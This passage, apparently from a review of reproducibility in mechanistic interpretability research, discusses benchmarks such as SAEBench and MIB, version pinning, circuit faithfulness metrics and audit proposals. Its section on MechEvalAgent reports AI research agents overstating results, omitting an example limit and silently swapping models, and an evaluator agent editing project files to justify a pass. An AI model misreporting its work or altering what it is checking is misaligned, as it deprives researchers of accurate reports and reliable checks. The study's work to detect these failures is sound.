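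The other study was Marks and Tegmark's work on how LLaMA-2-13B represents truth. They subtracted the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones to get a "truth direction". Adding this direction while the model processed a false statement made it more likely to label the statement true. The score is the share of the gap between the model's answers to true and false statements that the intervention closes. Murano's score was 0.88, compared with 0.85 in the original study. Subtracting the direction from true statements gave 0.98, compared with 0.97.

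Simple classifiers trained on the activations matched the original less closely. Across 24 comparisons, the largest difference in accuracy was 10.5 percentage points, which the paper doesn't explain. Makou and colleagues used fixed prompts and settings and did not test how the results depend on them. Their reproductions are therefore evidence that Murano can express these experiments, but not that two teams working independently in Murano would get the same numbers.

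### Pinned versions

The Hugging Face update showed that a script can give different results without anyone editing it. Version pinning prevents this by recording the exact version of every package the script uses. Developers call the complete list a lockfile, and anyone can use it to install the same packages later.

According to *SAE Bench*, the package page for version 0.6.0, the SAEBench developers keep a separate copy of the code, `stable_paper_version`, for the results in their paper. It has a lockfile, and they promise not to change it. They continue to develop the main version, for which they list tested package versions and warn that an ordinary installation may run into conflicts. The RAVEL crash in Chanin's audit was a problem of this kind.

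Each evaluation also has a file, `eval_config.py`, with its recommended settings. A researcher who changes none of them and uses the frozen copy should be able to reproduce the paper's scores. But the frozen copy also preserves bad settings, such as SCR at top-500, which mostly gave worse SAEs higher scores in Chanin's test. It presumably also lacks sae-probes, the most reliable evaluation in the audit, which was added to the suite later.

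Pinning software versions doesn't remove noise from random seeds or every difference caused by hardware. The developers suggest a larger batch size for graphics cards with more memory, but recommend using the same batch size for all the SAEs in a comparison because changing it can slightly affect some results. Two laboratories with the same lockfile but different cards could therefore get slightly different scores.

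### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025 to compare methods on fixed tasks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark and a competition based on it. The circuit tasks are indirect object identification (IOI), arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colors, and school science questions. The four language models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B.

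Each prompt comes with a fixed corrupted version. Researchers search for circuits on public training prompts and upload them, and the benchmark's software scores them on a private test set. This makes it harder to tune a method to the test. The faithfulness formula is

f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here m is the logit difference, N is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. Suppose the logit difference is 4 for the full model, 3 for the circuit, and −4 with everything ablated. The last value is negative because the replacement activations come from a prompt with a different answer. The score is then (3 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 87.5%. The formula in the IOI paper doesn't subtract the ablated baseline, so it would give 3/4 = 75% for the same circuit.

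The benchmark scores circuits at nine maximum sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model. This avoids comparing a circuit of 10 edges with one of 10,000. Such comparisons distorted many of the figures in Mahale's study. Two metrics summarize the nine scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best.

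A circuit that exactly matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of about 1 and a CMD of 0. If it favored the correct answer so strongly that f was always 1.5, its CPR would improve to 1.5, but its CMD would worsen to 0.5. CPR is suited to finding parts that help with the task, and CMD to explaining what the model does.

A method that combines the scores of several search algorithms had the best CPR for IOI in GPT-2 small, 2.43, and a CMD of 0.03. One set of circuits can't have both scores, because a CPR of 2.43 implies a CMD of at least 1.43. The method must have selected different edges for each metric, so even on this benchmark, "the IOI circuit" is ambiguous unless a paper names the metric.

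The benchmark also fixes the ablation used for scoring, which replaces activations with those from the corrupted prompt. The table gives the CMD scores (lower is better) for edge attribution patching when it used other replacement values during the search.

| Replacement during the search | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted prompt | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
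| Average | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Optimal constant | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Random circuits, for comparison | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The search did best when it used the same ablation as the scoring. Miller and colleagues had found a similar effect in their tiny compiled models. This advantage doesn't show that replacing activations with those from a corrupted prompt is better in general. On InterpBench, a set of transformers with known circuits, that method scored 0.73, while replacing activations with averages scored 0.78 and with optimal constants 0.77. Random circuits scored 0.44, so higher scores are better on this benchmark.

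The benchmark has a separate track for methods that locate a concept, such as a city's country, in the activations. A method in this track has to change the concept and produce the expected change in the model's answer.

Only four teams entered the competition, submitting ten methods, eight of them for circuits. The method with the highest CPR on GPT-2 small had scores for only three of the 11 combinations of model and task. The private multiple-choice test has 50 questions, and the published scores have no error bars, so small differences on that test may be noise.

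### Running the code behind a paper

A paper can state its metric and ablation clearly and still describe something other than what the code did. To check for this, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (*The Story is Not the Science*, 2026) built MechEvalAgent, a group of AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Code that read a research project and run its code.

They tested it on 30 interpretability projects. AI agents had carried out 20 of these, ten replicating known results and ten studying open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The other ten were code repositories from human researchers.

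The agents work through yes-or-no checklists on three topics. For coherence, they check whether the conclusions match the results and whether the code follows the plan. For reproducibility, they run the code, and an agent in a fresh session repeats the experiment without seeing the report and must get results within 5% of the original. For generalizability, they test the finding on another model or new examples. Bai and colleagues ran each evaluation three times and counted an item as passed only if it passed every time.

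More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. These figures pool research by AI agents and people, and a single minor fault is enough to count. One reproducibility check, for example, fails a project for repeating a block of code. Human judges agreed with MechEvalAgent on that check only 30% to 40% of the time. The share of all checks passed gives a better comparison:

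| | AI agents, replications | AI agents, open questions | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks passed | 75.0% | 75.7% | 78.9% |
| Projects that failed the check for error bars or significance tests | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| MechEvalAgent's agreement with human judges | 86.4% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Average time a human judge needed | 1.0 hours | 2.3 hours | 3.35 hours |

The overall pass rates are close, but the AI agents never reported uncertainty adequately. Some also drew conclusions that their results contradicted. In a replication of the IOI study, an agent wrote that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's logit difference. In another project, the code switched to GPT-2 Medium when the intended model failed to load. The human judges noticed the switch but not the reason for it.

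The human repositories had different problems. One repository, for a paper on erasing concepts from language models, lacked the code for two reported sets of experiments. Another had a notebook that wouldn't open because of a missing bracket. All the generalizability failures were in human repositories, partly because their demonstration code often worked only for particular architectures.

The clearest example of an unreported setting comes from an AI agent's replication of research on how GPT-2 predicts acronyms, such as "CEO" from "Chief Executive Officer". The agent reported a logit correlation of 0.66 for its circuit but didn't mention that its code had used only the first 20 examples, and the human judge missed the omission. MechEvalAgent repeated the experiment by following the written instructions, used the whole dataset, and got 0.72.

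The full dataset gave a better score, so the agent gained nothing from the omission, though the difference may be noise. If the software computed the correlation across examples, the standard error with 20 examples would be about 0.12, twice the difference between the scores. But a reader couldn't have known from the report that the score was so uncertain.

MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures that human judges identified, along with 51 that they missed. The judges were three of the paper's authors, and each project had only one judge, so their verdicts are an imperfect standard. When the evaluator couldn't run code, its agreement with the judges fell from above 80% to about 45%. In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, so the developers restricted its access.

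Rerunning the original code also reproduces its defaults. The replication revealed the 20-example limit because it followed the written plan instead of rerunning that code. A default that both the plan and the replication left unchanged would probably go unnoticed.

### A proposal for continuous review

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) argues that papers need continuing review after publication, in addition to peer review. It proposes a website where researchers could post replications, failed experiments and comments on single plots, and revise them at any time. These discussions would gradually produce guidelines, and software would track which assumptions each claim depends on.

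The main example concerns small networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as two ways of reordering five cards. One paper proposed a mechanism in 2023, and another contradicted it in 2024. Both had passed peer review. A third paper, in 2025, found that each was partly right, but that their results could not be compared directly because their methods differed.

The example shows why papers need to describe their methods precisely, but it is weaker evidence for a new reviewing system, because an ordinary paper resolved the conflict. Online comments are better evidence for one. Variengien reported the IOI circuit's lower score under causal scrubbing in a comment, and commenters helped find the mismatch in Heimersheim's K-means comparison. Lan and colleagues note that such corrections are scattered across forums and chat servers, where newcomers may never find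 them.

One proposal is for guidelines that set only minimal requirements and leave other choices to researchers. Studies would report their interventions, thresholds, datasets and code in a structured format, so that an auditor could recompute the results. They would also include negative cases and comparisons with random models. Passing the checklist would not certify that a study is correct. The proposal's proponents have not yet recruited users for its website, so nobody knows whether researchers would do this work when a new paper brings more credit.

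### The case against early standards

A standard can make one answer official before researchers have settled the question. Lan and colleagues want guidelines to stay open to revision to avoid "locking in assumptions too early". They also say that nobody should trust an audit system until people have tested it in practice.

In their own hypothetical audit, auditors examine a study of a model that detects signs of a heart attack in patients' descriptions. The study scores the model's components by the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors use the logit difference instead, several components that had scored as important have little or negative effect, so they reject the study's main claim. Zhang and Nanda's experiments support the preference for logit differences. But if a hospital acts whenever the probability of "urgent" passes a cutoff, that probability matters too, and a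 rule that always rejected it as a metric would be too strict.

Some basic concepts are also unsettled. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) describes the field as arguably still "pre-paradigmatic", with no clear principles for deciding when a finding about one model applies to another. It isn't even clear when two models have the same circuit.

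Trott compared attention heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models of four sizes, with nine training seeds for each. The heads emerged at a similar time in all the models, after about 1,000 training steps, but their positions varied much more. These models would count as different under a standard that compared circuits by location, but as alike under one based on what the heads do or when they appear. This is a good reason not to adopt one official measure of circuit similarity yet, though Trott wasn't arguing against standards.

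Lan and colleagues reply that early drafts would reveal where researchers disagree, and that the literature may become too large and varied to organize if researchers wait. They also expect general methods such as activation patching to last, even if particular techniques don't. However, the settings for these methods change quickly. In 2026 alone, TransformerLens reversed its default for weight processing and then removed its old loader.

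The objections apply much more to rules about which method to use than to rules about what to report. A guideline that requires zero ablation could hold back a better method, but one that only requires papers to state which ablation they used remains useful whichever method turns out to be best. One precedent that Lan and colleagues cite, the MIAME standard for experiments that measure the activity of many genes at once, is a reporting standard.

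### A methods statement for two scores

The statement below gives enough detail to recompute one SAE score and one circuit score. The results and most of the settings are invented, but the software versions are real.

| | SAE score | Circuit score |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Loss recovered: 92.5% | Logit difference recovered: 80% |
| Model | Gemma-2-2B, residual stream after layer 12 | GPT-2 small |
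| Software | SAELens 6.14.2, with a lockfile in the code repository | TransformerLens 2.16.1, old loader, with a lockfile |
| Weight processing | None, as in the SAE's training | LayerNorm and value biases folded; writing weights and unembedding centered |
| Start token | Added; the SAE doesn't replace its activation | Added to every prompt |
| Data | 2,000 OpenWebText passages of 128 tokens, without padding | 1,000 IOI prompts from 15 templates, half with each name order |
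| Formula | (ablated loss − SAE loss) / (ablated loss − clean loss) = (7.0 − 3.3) / (7.0 − 3.0) | circuit's logit difference / full model's = 2.8 / 3.5 |
| Averaging order | Average each loss over all predicted tokens, then divide | Average each logit difference over all prompts, then divide |
| Ablation | Average activation over 10,000 other passages | Edges outside the circuit, at all positions, set to the average over 1,500 ABC prompts |
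| Threshold | The SAE's stored activation cutoff; L0 is 78 on these passages | Edges with an estimated effect above 0.01 on the logit difference; 412 edges kept |
| Seeds | Five samples of passages, standard deviation 0.2 points; one trained SAE | Five samples of prompts, standard deviation 3 points; one circuit search |

The last row covers only the variation from sampling the test data. Retraining the SAE or repeating the circuit search could change the scores more.

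A library could print most of these lines automatically, much as sacreBLEU prints its signature.
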